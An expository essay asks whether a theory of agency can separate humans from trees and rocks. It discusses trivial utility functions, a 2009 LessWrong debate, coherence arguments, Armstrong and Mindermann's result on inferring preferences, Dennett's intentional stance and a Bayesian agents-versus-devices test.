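# Can a theory of agency count humans as agents but not trees and rocks?

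## The question and what an answer must do

An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. A woman who walks to a shop because she has run out of milk is an agent in this sense, and philosophers, economists and biologists would all readily call her one. It is harder to say what makes that description true. Her body consists of the same kinds of particles as a tree or a rock and is subject to the same physical laws. In principle, a physicist could describe her whole walk as a sequence of mechanical and chemical events without using the word "goal", and could do the same for a tree that leans towards a gap in the canopy or a rock that rolls down a bank. Yet most people would say immediately, without any measurement or theory, that the woman is pursuing a goal and the rock is not.

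A theory of agency replaces our quick judgement about what counts as an agent with a stated rule. For any system, the rule should determine whether it is an agent, or to what degree, and provide a reason. It is an open question whether any rule can separate people from trees and rocks without having the answer built into it.

### Five test cases

A rule that classifies people and rocks correctly may still misclassify things in between, so it helps to consider some hard cases as well as the easy ones.

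- A rock. If a rock comes out as an agent, probably everything does. Even a rock is not quite inert, since it takes in heat by day and gives it off at night, so "it does nothing" is a poor reason for excluding it.
- A tree. Its leaves turn to the light, its roots grow towards water, and new wood closes over its wounds. All of this helps to keep the tree alive, and it looks a good deal like pursuit. Most people who deny that trees are agents would struggle to name the fact that the denial rests on.
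- A waking human. This is the clear positive case. Anyone whose rule excludes waking humans has changed the subject.
- A dormant human, meaning a living human who is not acting now, for example someone asleep, anaesthetised or in a coma. From the outside a patient on an operating table does less than many plants do. Hardly anyone thinks that she stopped wanting to see her children when the anaesthetic took hold.
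- A dead human. For a short while after death the brain keeps nearly all of its structure and has none of its activity, which makes this case useful for finding out whether a rule depends on what a system does or on how it is built.

People are generally sure whether a rock or a waking human is an agent, fairly sure about a tree or a dormant human, and unsure about a dead human.

### Policies, preferences and counterfactuals

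Most of the proposed rules use the same few concepts. A *policy* is the rule that gives a system's output for each history of inputs. A simple thermostat has the policy "heating on below 19 degrees, off otherwise". A probabilistic policy gives a distribution π(yₜ | x₁, …, xₜ) over the next output yₜ, given the inputs so far, x₁, …, xₜ. Rocks have policies too, since they warm up in the sun and move when pushed hard enough. A policy leaves out how the system works inside. Two thermostats can share a policy even if one contains a metal strip and the other a chip, and in principle somebody could write down a person's entire policy as a look-up table, a huge list that pairs each possible history with a response.

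A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome or history, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. Arbital's *Standard agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work, lists such a function among the standard features of an agent. According to Arbital, a ranking alone is not enough because the agent has to combine its preferences with probabilities. Suppose the woman ranks fresh milk above powdered milk, and powdered milk above none. She can buy powdered milk at the corner, or walk to a distant shop that has fresh milk half the time and otherwise has none. Her ranking does not settle what she should do. If the utilities are 10, 6 and 0, the walk has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is less than 6, so she should buy the powdered milk. If powdered milk has a utility of only 4, her ranking is the same but she should walk. Utilities summarise which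 outcomes an agent would choose over others, and are not amounts of a substance that the agent craves or collects.

*Preference*, as distinct from power, is what a system would bring about if it could. A prisoner in a locked cell prefers to be outside but has no power to get there, and a guard who watched him sit on his bunk for a year might see very little sign of the preference. This makes it hard to infer goals directly from behaviour, since a system that stays still may have strong preferences or none.

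A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would happen if something were different. If the shop had been shut, the woman would have gone on to the next one. If the bank had been steeper, the rock would have rolled further. Both statements are true, so the fact that counterfactuals hold of a system cannot distinguish her from the rock. But she may also have pictured the shut shop before she left home and planned for it. If so, her brain contained a representation of a situation that never occurred, and that representation helped cause her walk. Such a representation is an ordinary physical thing, just as a drawing of an unbuilt bridge is made of the same ink and paper as a drawing of a real one. The rock contains no representation of a steeper bank, although someone watching it may picture one.

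The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and expecting it to act rationally on them. For example, a chess computer's calculations have almost nothing in common with human thought, and its opponent could not trace them. But an opponent who assumes that the machine "wants" to win and "knows" the rules can dismiss the obviously bad moves in advance, and so predicts its play better than someone who assumes nothing. On a common reading of Dennett, a system is an agent exactly to the extent that this kind of prediction is useful, and there is no further fact about whether it is an agent.

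### The 2009 exchange

In August 2009 Anna Salamon posted an outline of a planned series on decision theory to LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning. She and Steve Rayhawk had been working on Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, based on its prediction of what the chooser will do. Salamon thought that people disagreed about the problem because they disagreed about counterfactuals, and she wanted to explain what the words "could" and "should" contribute to a decision.

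Salamon imagined a designer who builds a creature called Joe and sends him out to win things for the designer. Joe might be what she called a could/should agent, which considers the things it could do and works out which of them it should do. She contrasted such agents with look-up tables and "non-agent-like jumbles of wires". If the designer knows nothing about Joe's world, the best Joe might be a bundle of wires that happens to have useful physical effects. She argued that a could/should agent becomes a sensible design when Joe's wiring affects the outcome only through his policy, and when computation is limited. If Joe plays chess, for example, he can concentrate on the position in front of him, so the designer need not store a reply to every position that might arise.

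Commenters disputed that contrast. Vladimir Nesov saw no salient distinction, since an agent is also a jumble of wires. Silas Barta complained that he could describe anything, even a planet, in terms of "could" and "should", and asked what it would mean for a system not to be built that way. Another definition offered in the comments was that an agent is an algorithm that compares possible outputs and picks the one it prefers. A sceptic replied that people are made of meat, and that a theory that finds preferences in them ought to find preferences in a tree or a rock too, however ridiculous that seems. A comment further down the thread, about a person who has just died, stated the challenge more generally. Anyone whose theory draws a line between agents and other things must rigorously explain where the line falls, without relying on an "anthropomorphic scale" that ranks things by how much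 they resemble us.

Some participants cared about the question because they hoped to contribute to the theory of what they called Friendly AI, artificial intelligence that acts on what humans want. One commenter wrote that humans have too little power to bring about what they prefer, and that the preference is what should be preserved. A theory that could establish what a person would bring about if she had the power would let a stronger party help her, knowing in advance that she would welcome it. The theory would have to derive this from a description of the person as a physical object. But an atom-by-atom description of a brain doesn't list wants, so inferring preferences from it always requires interpretation, and many interpretations are possible.

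The commenter who had proposed the algorithmic definition granted that Friendly AI might need such a theory but thought it a separate matter. Salamon had asked why anyone would design a could/should agent, and an informal notion of "agent" seemed good enough for that question. The sceptic agreed up to a point, but objected that people who sort agents from non-agents informally are relying on their own brains, which are not powerful enough to extract anybody's preferences. A mechanism that could extract them would presumably also detect agents where people cannot see any. If so, a rigorous theory might well disagree with common sense about which things are agents, and the disagreement would not by itself be a fault in the theory.

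### Four demands

The challenge unpacks into four demands on a rule.

1. The rule does not mention humans, or anything that merely stands in for them.
2. It applies to a physical or statistical description of a system.
3. Its threshold is not arbitrary.
4. Its verdicts on hard cases follow from the rule.

A definition of agency can easily include a stand-in for "human", even though few theorists would use the word itself. For example, the rule that agents are systems with a nervous system classifies four of the five test cases as most people would. The exception is the dead human, which it counts as an agent until the nerves decay. But unless the rule's author can explain what nerve cells contribute to the pursuit of goals, they are in the rule only because humans have them. Defining agents as "whatever strikes people as purposeful" is worse, because the classification then depends entirely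 on human judgment.

The description that a rule works on might give the positions of particles over an hour, or a long record of inputs and outputs with the frequency of each. It cannot use words such as "choice" or "aim", because whoever used them would already have decided that the system is an agent. Definitions of agency are often circular in this way. They start from actions, but an action turns out to be something an agent does.

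A threshold for agency can be arbitrary. Suppose a rule scores each system by the number of different stimuli to which it responds in different ways, and the rock scores 5, the tree 300 and the waking human 10 million. Any cut-off between 300 and 10 million counts the human as an agent but not the tree or the rock. But the rule gives no reason to prefer a cut-off of 1,000 to one of 100, which would make the tree an agent. A better theory would itself determine the threshold, for instance as the point at which a goal-based explanation of the behaviour starts to work better than a mechanical one. Another option is to have no threshold and accept degrees of agency. That may well be wise, and some people who work on the subject doubt that a natural sharp definition exists. The theorist then has to justify the scale and explain why a high score means more agency and not, say, more complexity.

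Suppose a theory says that agents are systems now moving towards something they lack. People in dreamless sleep are a hard case because they fail this test. A defender could extend the theory to count them because they will act in the morning, but the extension would also count a fertilised human egg, which will act given a few years. The defender must either accept that result or find a reason within the theory to treat eight hours of waiting differently from several years of growth.

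### Intuition as evidence

A rule that counts everything as an agent meets all four demands, and so does a rule that counts nothing as one. The complaint against both is that they contradict judgements people hold with great confidence and don't explain how the woman differs from the rock. So intuition has a part in choosing a theory of agency, but it is difficult to use it without letting it determine the result.

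Temperature is a useful comparison. People told hot from cold by touch long before they had thermometers, and nobody would have trusted an early thermometer that put ice above boiling water. Touch was their evidence that the thermometer measured the right thing. But physicists' definition of temperature does not mention touch, and touch can be wrong by that definition. An iron railing and a wooden bench left outside all night have the same temperature, but the railing feels much colder because iron draws heat out of the hand faster. If physicists had defined temperature as how things feel to the touch, touch could not have been wrong about the railing.

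A theorist of agency can test a rule on the rock and the waking human, as with the ice and the boiling water. A rule that gets either wrong is a poor candidate. The theorist can then apply a rule that passes to the tree, the dormant human and the dead one. The results are informative as long as nobody adjusted the rule to produce them. The invented stimulus score would not give informative results, because its author could move the tree across the line by choosing a different number.

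The tree is also a bad choice for calibration because people disagree about whether plants are agents. Psychologists who studied the Ngöbe, an Indigenous people of Panama, describe a concept of agency among them that centres on ecological relations. They conclude that this concept comes from a distinct theory of communication, rather than from overextending Western ideas about the mind. A theorist who assumes from the start that trees are not agents has taken a side in that disagreement before working on the rule.

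## Why any object can be read as pursuing a goal

If an agent is anything whose behaviour maximises a utility function, then every rock, tree and person is an agent, because anyone who knows a system's policy can write down a utility function that the policy maximises. The definition does seem to need no reference to people, and economists already describe buyers and sellers as maximising utility.

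### The trivial utility function

Take any system with a policy π that gives one definite output for each history. Write h for the history up to some moment and a for what the system does next. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if π gives the output a after the history h, and 0 otherwise.

A system that follows π scores 1 at every step, for a total of T over T steps. A system that departs from π scores 0 at each step where it does so, which makes its total lower. Therefore π maximises U, whatever π is.

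Suppose a rock has two possible outputs each minute, staying and rolling, and its policy is to stay unless something pushes it hard. A utility function U gives 1 for each minute in which the rock follows this policy and 0 otherwise. Over an undisturbed hour the rock scores 60, whereas one that rolled by itself in minute 20 and then lay still again would score 59. The rock's behaviour is perfect by this measure, so somebody could say that it wants to lie where it is. The same method works for the woman who has run out of milk, though U must cover more histories and actions. It gives 1 to putting on her coat after she finds the fridge empty, to walking on to the next shop after she finds the shop shut, and to tripping if she trips on the kerb.

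The formula needs a small change for systems whose histories can end. A firework's policy is to explode when lit, which ends its history with a score of 1. A firework that failed to explode would score 0 at that step, but if it then did what π prescribes for a dud over the next nine steps, it would finish with 9, so exploding would no longer be optimal. To prevent this, U can give 0 at every step after a system first departs from π. If the policy involves chance, U can give 1 to every output that has a nonzero probability under the policy, so no other policy can score higher.

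U is only a copy of the policy. Writing U down requires already knowing what the system does, so U cannot help anyone predict the system. By contrast, a neighbour who knows only that the woman wants milk can guess what she will do when the shop is shut.

### What follows from the construction

The construction is philosophically interesting because it affects coherence arguments. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one she prefers. A trader can offer her three swaps in turn, after which she has the fruit she started with and three fewer pennies. Considerations like this support von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose choices among gambles satisfy a few axioms chooses as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function. Some writers on AI inferred that a very capable machine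 would maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals.

Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, rejected the second half of that inference in a 2018 essay. One of his examples was a robot that only twitches, such as a random number generator wired to some motors. It maximises the trivial utility function, and no trader can exploit it for money, but hardly anyone would say that it has a goal. Shah also considered defining a system's preferences by how it would choose between two histories if it had plenty of time to think, but this definition also applies to thermostats and rocks. A theorist may answer that a rock can't choose, but then has to define choosing in a way that leaves out thermostats and rocks, which is the original problem.

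Shah's argument shows only that "it maximises some utility function" carries no information when the function may depend on whole histories. It doesn't show that goals are unreal. Shah expected that a system working from an explicitly represented utility function would usually behave in a goal-directed way, because a function has to be fairly simple for a system to store it.

Later replies mostly accept this. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, any observed history is consistent with coherence, because the system could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force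 for goal-directed behavior*, takes goal-directed behavior to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and defends the view that coherence arguments push advanced AI toward it. She may well be right about how such systems will tend to develop, but that would not provide a test for agency that excludes rocks.

Other defenders of the coherence arguments appeal to selection. Evolution, like the training of an AI system, favors results, so it eliminates creatures that waste energy running in circles. This argument adds information about how the system came to exist, which the utility function alone did not contain. That information would distinguish the woman from the rock, but not from the tree, whose ancestors went through the same selection.

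Another suggestion is to let the utility function depend only on the state of the world at each moment, and not on histories or actions. This blocks the trivial construction, but the rock still qualifies, because by lying still it maximises a function that gives 1 whenever it is in its present spot. The restriction also makes the woman's behaviour harder to account for. Suppose she strolls round the block and comes home, and the state records only where she is. No utility function of this kind makes the stroll strictly better than every alternative, since if she liked somewhere on the route best she would have stayed there, and if she liked home best she would never have left. The theorist can solve this by including her memory of the walk, or her mood after it, in the state, but then someone has to decide what belongs in a state, and the rock still qualifies whatever they decide about her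 memory or mood.

### The planet that might want to be a whale

The participants in the 2009 exchange reached the same difficulty through physics. Silas Barta gave the example of a planet that "should" change its velocity according to the law of gravitation, and "could" go elsewhere if the bodies around it had different masses or positions. He thought people were no different in this respect. We say a woman on a cliff could jump if she wanted to, even if the state of her brain makes it physically impossible that she will. If we can say "could" of her despite determinism, we can say it of the planet too.

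Vladimir Nesov replied that where a planet goes has nothing to do with where it should go. If it were heading for Earth, he would say that it should turn away. Barta correctly objected that this was Nesov's preference, not the planet's. But Nesov also complained that Barta's reading left no room for error. If a planet "should" do whatever gravity makes it do, it can never go wrong. The woman does go wrong when she walks to the shop on a day when it is shut, so a utility function that assigns that trip the highest utility doesn't represent her goal.

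Barta also appealed to the tendency of physical systems to minimise their free energy, roughly the energy available to do work. Nesov doubted that this was the right quantity for a planet, whose motion physicists derive from the principle of least action. Each path that a body might take between two points in a given time has a quantity called the action, and the real path is the one that minimises it (strictly, makes it stationary, meaning that small changes to the path leave the action almost unchanged). This looks rather like a traveller choosing the best route. Nesov objected that such a law, which physicists call variational, is a convenient way to write down what will happen, and that many different functions have their best value at the same place.

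For example, a marble settles at the lowest point of a bowl, next to the 3-centimetre mark on a ruler. If x is its position on the ruler, its resting place minimises its height, but also maximises −(x − 3)² and the function that is 1 at x = 3 and 0 everywhere else. The first description implies a goal of being low, while the other two imply a goal of being at that particular spot, presumably even if somebody moved the bowl. The marble's resting place fits all three equally well. Human bodies also obey the principle of least action, but nobody thinks that the woman goes to the shop to keep her action small.

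Nesov added that the planet might want to be a whale but be unable to become one. Its orbit would look the same either way. Barta answered that free energy would stop the planet from taking even the first step towards being a whale. But he conceded that if people can want the impossible, he had no evidence that the planet didn't.

Neither of them clearly wins the argument. Nesov was right that obeying a minimum principle is not the same as wanting something. But his argument from many functions gives no reason to credit the woman with a preference and not the planet, since her walk also maximises countless functions. The whale example is also a problem, because if never moving towards an end is no evidence against wanting it, an orbit is compatible with any desire. Barta finally fell back on the claim that the planet has not identified being a whale as a goal that it is pursuing. That is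 more promising, but it is a claim about what the planet contains rather than how it moves.

Nesov also held that a theory that finds preferences in people ought to find them in trees and rocks too. It is reasonable to demand that the theory apply to rocks, but it need not find preferences in them. A procedure for finding real square roots applies to −4 and correctly returns "none". A theory of preference could do the same for a rock, provided its author can explain what the rock lacks.

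### Planners and rewards

So far we have assumed that the woman always does what best serves her goal, so her behaviour reveals it directly. But people are forgetful and biased, so a realistic theory needs a way to infer both what she wants and how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both.

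Armstrong and Mindermann represent what a person wants by a reward function R, which assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely, so further observation cannot help. Even then, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner that makes the pair compatible with π, because a planner can return π for every reward function.

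In a model with two states and two actions, the woman stays at home when there is milk and goes to the shop when there is none. Let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 to the action she takes in each state and 0 to the other.

| State | Reward for staying | Reward for going to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Milk in the fridge | 1 | 0 |
| No milk | 0 | 1 |

A greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, turns this table into her policy. An anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest, does the same if every 1 in the table becomes −1. On that reading, she hates everything she does and always chooses the worst option. An indifferent planner returns her policy even if every reward is 0, in which case she acts as she does without wanting anything. Armstrong and Mindermann call these planner-reward pairs degenerate. R_π is the trivial utility function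 again. They wrote about humans, but their construction doesn't depend on that. If we replace the two states with "pushed" and "not pushed" and the actions with "roll" and "stay", the same three readings fit the rock.

Anyone who wants to help her therefore risks failing badly. Regret is the difference between the reward the best policy would have earned and the reward actually earned. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem of Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy the helper adopts, some reward function makes the regret at least half as large as the worst possible. Since her behaviour is consistent with every reward function, the helper cannot rule out that this one is hers.

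When too many explanations fit, the usual approach is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Suppose the shortest program for the woman's policy is a million bits long. A program for any compatible pair can produce the policy with one more step, applying p to R, so it can't be much shorter than a million bits. But each degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few extra instructions, so its shortest program is barely longer than that. All three degenerate pairs therefore rank near the top for simplicity.

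They also argue that the sensible pair is more complex because it has to specify the exact size of every bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. They acknowledge that this is a conjecture. The proofs require a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program. But simplicity would be insufficient even if the conjecture were false, because for any pair (p, R) there is a pair (−p, −R) that produces the same behaviour and is about as simple, where −p treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Even if simplicity led an observer to a sensible account on which the woman likes milk, it could not exclude the account on which she dislikes it and is systematically wrong about how to avoid it.

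Changing the measure of simplicity helps little. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalise the greedy planner, which has to check every action, but the indifferent planner avoids the penalty because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. If we instead require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, a mixture of degenerate pairs, each covering some of the states, can meet the requirement.

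People nevertheless often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a later essay, applies the result to Dennett's intentional stance.

That essay distinguishes attributing preferences to someone to predict their behavior from attributing preferences to satisfy them, and holds that an attribution can be good for one purpose without being good for the other. If that is right, being able to predict the woman's behavior by attributing goals to her might show that she has goals without showing what they are.

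Facts about a person's internal workings could show which goal she is pursuing when her behavior fits more than one. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls with a strong hand. She may want his money, or she may want to charm him by letting him win, having inferred from his confidence that he holds the better cards. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives, yet both lead her to call. If she wants the money, her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. If she wants to charm Bob, it estimates that chance from his manner and calls if it is below a half. Someone who could read the algorithm could tell which goal she has, as long as the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that, but brains don't have such labels.

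### Readings that converge

Nesov thought that an interpreter has to start with a subjective guess about a system's preferences and then refine it by examining the system. He suggested that this process could separate humans from rocks. For a rock, the interpreter could start from too many arbitrary guesses, and different guesses would lead to different results. A human's structure "possibly creates a strong attractor", meaning that many different first guesses would lead to nearly the same final reading.

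As a toy example, suppose an interpreter guesses a number for how much the woman cares about fresh milk, and each examination of her brain replaces the guess with half of itself plus 5. A first guess of 0 becomes 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. A first guess of 40 becomes 25, then 17.5, then 13.75. Both approach 10, so the answer depends on her and not on the first guess. If examining the rock leaves every guess unchanged, 0 stays at 0 and 40 at 40, so the answer depends entirely on the interpreter's first guess.

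This would be a real difference between the woman and the rock, and it would not depend on resemblance to humans. But Nesov offered no procedure for refining the guesses. Anyone proposing one would have to specify the possible readings and the permitted first guesses without mentioning people, and apply the same procedure to everything. They would then have to show that nearly all first guesses about a human lead to one reading, and that first guesses about a rock do not. The claim about the rock might fail, because a procedure that strips out unnecessary detail might reduce every reading of the rock to "wants nothing", which is also convergence. The test would then have to be convergence on some actual preference.

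The reversal of signs also creates a problem for convergence. Suppose the procedure uses only behaviour and simplicity, and treats a pair and its negative alike, so that starting from the negative of a reading produces the negative of each later reading. If every first guess about the woman led to the same final reading, that reading would have to be its own negative. Its reward function would then be 0 everywhere, which means that she wants nothing. To do better, the procedure must use something that distinguishes the two signs, such as the structure of her brain or an assumption about what people usually want. That assumption would bring back the human standard that the theory was supposed to do without.

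Some evidence also suggests that people interpreting behaviour are only weakly drawn to a single reading. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions. A better procedure might converge on one reading where people do not, but even where people agree, their agreement doesn't prove that such a procedure would converge.

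### Constraints that could draw a line

A rock can be read as pursuing a goal because the interpreter may choose any utility function, or any planner and reward, that fits the rock's behavior. To count humans as agents but not rocks, a theory must restrict that choice. Simplicity is still a candidate for the restriction, because Armstrong and Mindermann compared goal-based readings only with one another. A theorist can instead ask whether a goal-based account of a system does better than a mechanical one, and can use Bayesian methods to compare them.

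Another candidate is intervention, where a theorist changes what the system's behaviour brings about and sees whether the behaviour adapts. Another is robustness, which is whether the system reaches the same end from many starting points and after disturbances. A theorist could also count only goals that contribute to self-maintenance, but that might favour the tree as much as the woman. Or a theorist could require agents to contain a mechanism that represents and compares options. This would make sense of Barta's last claim about the planet, but the theorist would need a way to recognise such a mechanism without also finding it in the rock, which according to one old argument implements every computation.

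## Comparing a goal-based explanation with a mechanical one

Any goal-based description of a system competes with descriptions that don't mention goals. "It stays where it is unless something pushes it" covers nearly everything the rock does, so describing what the rock wants adds little. A short mechanical description of the woman who has run out of milk is much harder to find. A rule that counts a system as an agent when its best goal-based description beats its best mechanical one might therefore separate her from the rock without mentioning people. But the rule needs a way to measure which description is better.

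### The lectern and the thermostat

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, the observer uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing works as designed. People can use this stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. From the intentional stance, the observer works out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act accordingly. By default, the observer assumes that it believes whatever truths are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. For example, if a woman has looked in the fridge and there is no milk, the observer assumes she believes that there is none.

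Dennett thinks this strategy works on a surprising range of things. Trappers use it on mammals. Gardeners who expect late spring storms should plant apple varieties that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring". An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into second-best paths, which was a useful guide to protecting a water pump.

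Dennett's strategy of predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires seems to work even on a lectern. If the lectern believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there, it would rationally stay put, which is what it does. If that were enough to make the lectern an agent, everything would count as an agent. Dennett replies that attributing this belief and desire to the lectern doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict before. We already knew the lectern would stay put, and chose the belief and desire to fit.

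The mechanical explanation of a lectern's behaviour, that it stays where it is unless something pushes it, predicts at least as well as the goal-based one and requires fewer assumptions. The goal-based explanation does have some predictive power, since someone who had never seen a lectern, and was told only that this one wanted to stay where it was, would predict its behaviour quite well. But it does worse when somebody pushes the lectern, because a rational agent determined to stay at the centre of the civilised world would presumably try to get back, and the lectern doesn't.

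Another worry is that the comparison only measures our ignorance. Dennett discusses an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every particle in a human body. They would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us, so perhaps we are agents only to observers as limited as ourselves. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. They might predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, but not see that countless other movements, or another broker's voice, would have had the same effect on the market.

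Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Mrs Gardner answers the phone, and her side of the conversation makes it clear that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and that she wants him to buy wine on the way. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating everything that happens on the way, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away. To the Martian, the human's success would look like magic. Dennett concludes that adopting the intentional stance is a free choice, but that how well it succeeds is an objective fact.

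This is a good reply to the charge of subjectivity, but it doesn't show that the patterns have to involve goals. A Martian who tracked every molecule of a rolling rock could also fail to notice that any rock of roughly that shape would have ended up at the bottom of the bank. With the rock, as with the broker, many different details would have led to the same result.

Dennett counts a thermostat as a very simple case, with perhaps half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. Nothing in the mechanism ties these beliefs to temperature, since the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if somebody connected it differently. Suppose an engineer gives it an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs it could do without being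 rebuilt, until in practice only one interpretation of its internal states remains. Dennett denies that there is any "magic moment" on the way from thermostats to people. His scale of agency therefore depends on how reliably the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour and how tightly the system's structure and surroundings constrain the interpretation, which is close to Nesov's idea of interpretations that converge.

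Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He defends goal-based explanation for an animal that looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, so "it wants food" unifies facts that a mechanical account treats separately. A simple thermostat would fail this condition, because one mechanism explains every occasion on which it turns on the heating. Bennett's condition is attractive because it specifies what the goal must add to the explanation, and it also explains why the lectern is a poor candidate for agency.

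### Patterns and what they cost

A decade later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) offered a way to measure the contribution. He printed rectangles of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones along each row, and added varying amounts of random noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Transmitting "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions takes fewer. Ten bits are enough to identify a dot, so listing nine exceptions takes about 90 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has found that description.

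Dennett points out in a footnote that naming one rectangle "F" and transmitting only that letter doesn't really shorten the message. A system of names has to cover every possible rectangle, and there are so many that the names would need up to 900 bits each. The trivial utility function fails for much the same reason, since the single letter U stands for a whole policy.

His larger example comes from the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is on or off and a single rule determines what happens next. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and any other cell will be off. In principle, somebody could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. To predict its next move from the rule, an observer would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who treats the pattern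 as a chess player only has to look for a good move. This takes far less work, though the prediction will sometimes fail because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine.

Something can have a description shorter than a full list of its behaviour without being an agent. "In the same place every minute" summarises an hour of a rock's behaviour in one line, so the rock has a real pattern. To exclude the rock, the theorist must ask whether the best goal-based description is better than the best description without goals.

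Even a successful goal-based explanation may leave it partly open what the agent's goals are. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute different beliefs to the same woman. Both predict her well over the long run, but they disagree in some important cases, and each treats his own failed predictions as noise. Dennett thinks there need not be any further fact about which of them has found her real beliefs. Brown and Jones could therefore both be right to call her an agent.

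### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. They call a system a device when they describe it directly by its input-output rule, and an agent when they describe it by the function it optimises. Every system can have both descriptions, and the calculation gives the probability of each based only on the system's behaviour.

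They start informally with three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a thrown stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "if it is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as the goal-based one, "keep the temperature close to the setting". The third example is a game-playing computer, and they use the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. The network on its own only reacts to the position on the board, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. By this standard, a look-up table that played well would also be an agent, so the test does not preserve Salamon's contrast between look-up tables and agents that consider what they could do.

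Since the observer does not know which device or which agent a system might be, each side of the comparison is a mixture, a weighted average over many possibilities. If x is the sequence of inputs and y the sequence of outputs, the device mixture is

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x),

where d(y | x) is the probability that device d gives to those outputs, and w_d is its weight before any evidence comes in. The weights add up to 1.

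The agent mixture M_g averages over goals in the same way. For each goal, an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε, the agent's rate of error, so the formula also averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior probabilities of a half, and Bayes' rule then yields

P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

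The test uses a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle can move up, down, left or right. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is in the cell in front of it. An agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and can plan a route over the whole map. The results are negative log likelihoods, or minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gives to the moves. Lower numbers are better, and a difference of 1 means that the probability differs by a factor of about 2.7.

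| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, so the agent mixture makes the triangle's moves e^6.85, or about 944, times as probable as the device mixture does. With equal priors, the probability that the triangle is an agent is 944/945, or about 99.9 per cent. The triangle that takes the long way round also counts as an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and a device that reacted only to nearby cells would be unlikely to get there.

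The result for the random triangle is less reassuring. An observer who gave each of the four moves a probability of a quarter would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.63, better than either mixture. Neither description explains the triangle's moves, but the rule has to divide all the probability between them, and it gives 92 per cent to "device".

The comparison depends on which goals are listed, as the triangle that turns at walls shows. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge the temptation to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, but they think it fades once we see how simple the reactive rule is. They may be right, but avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so their calculation never compared that explanation with the reactive rule.

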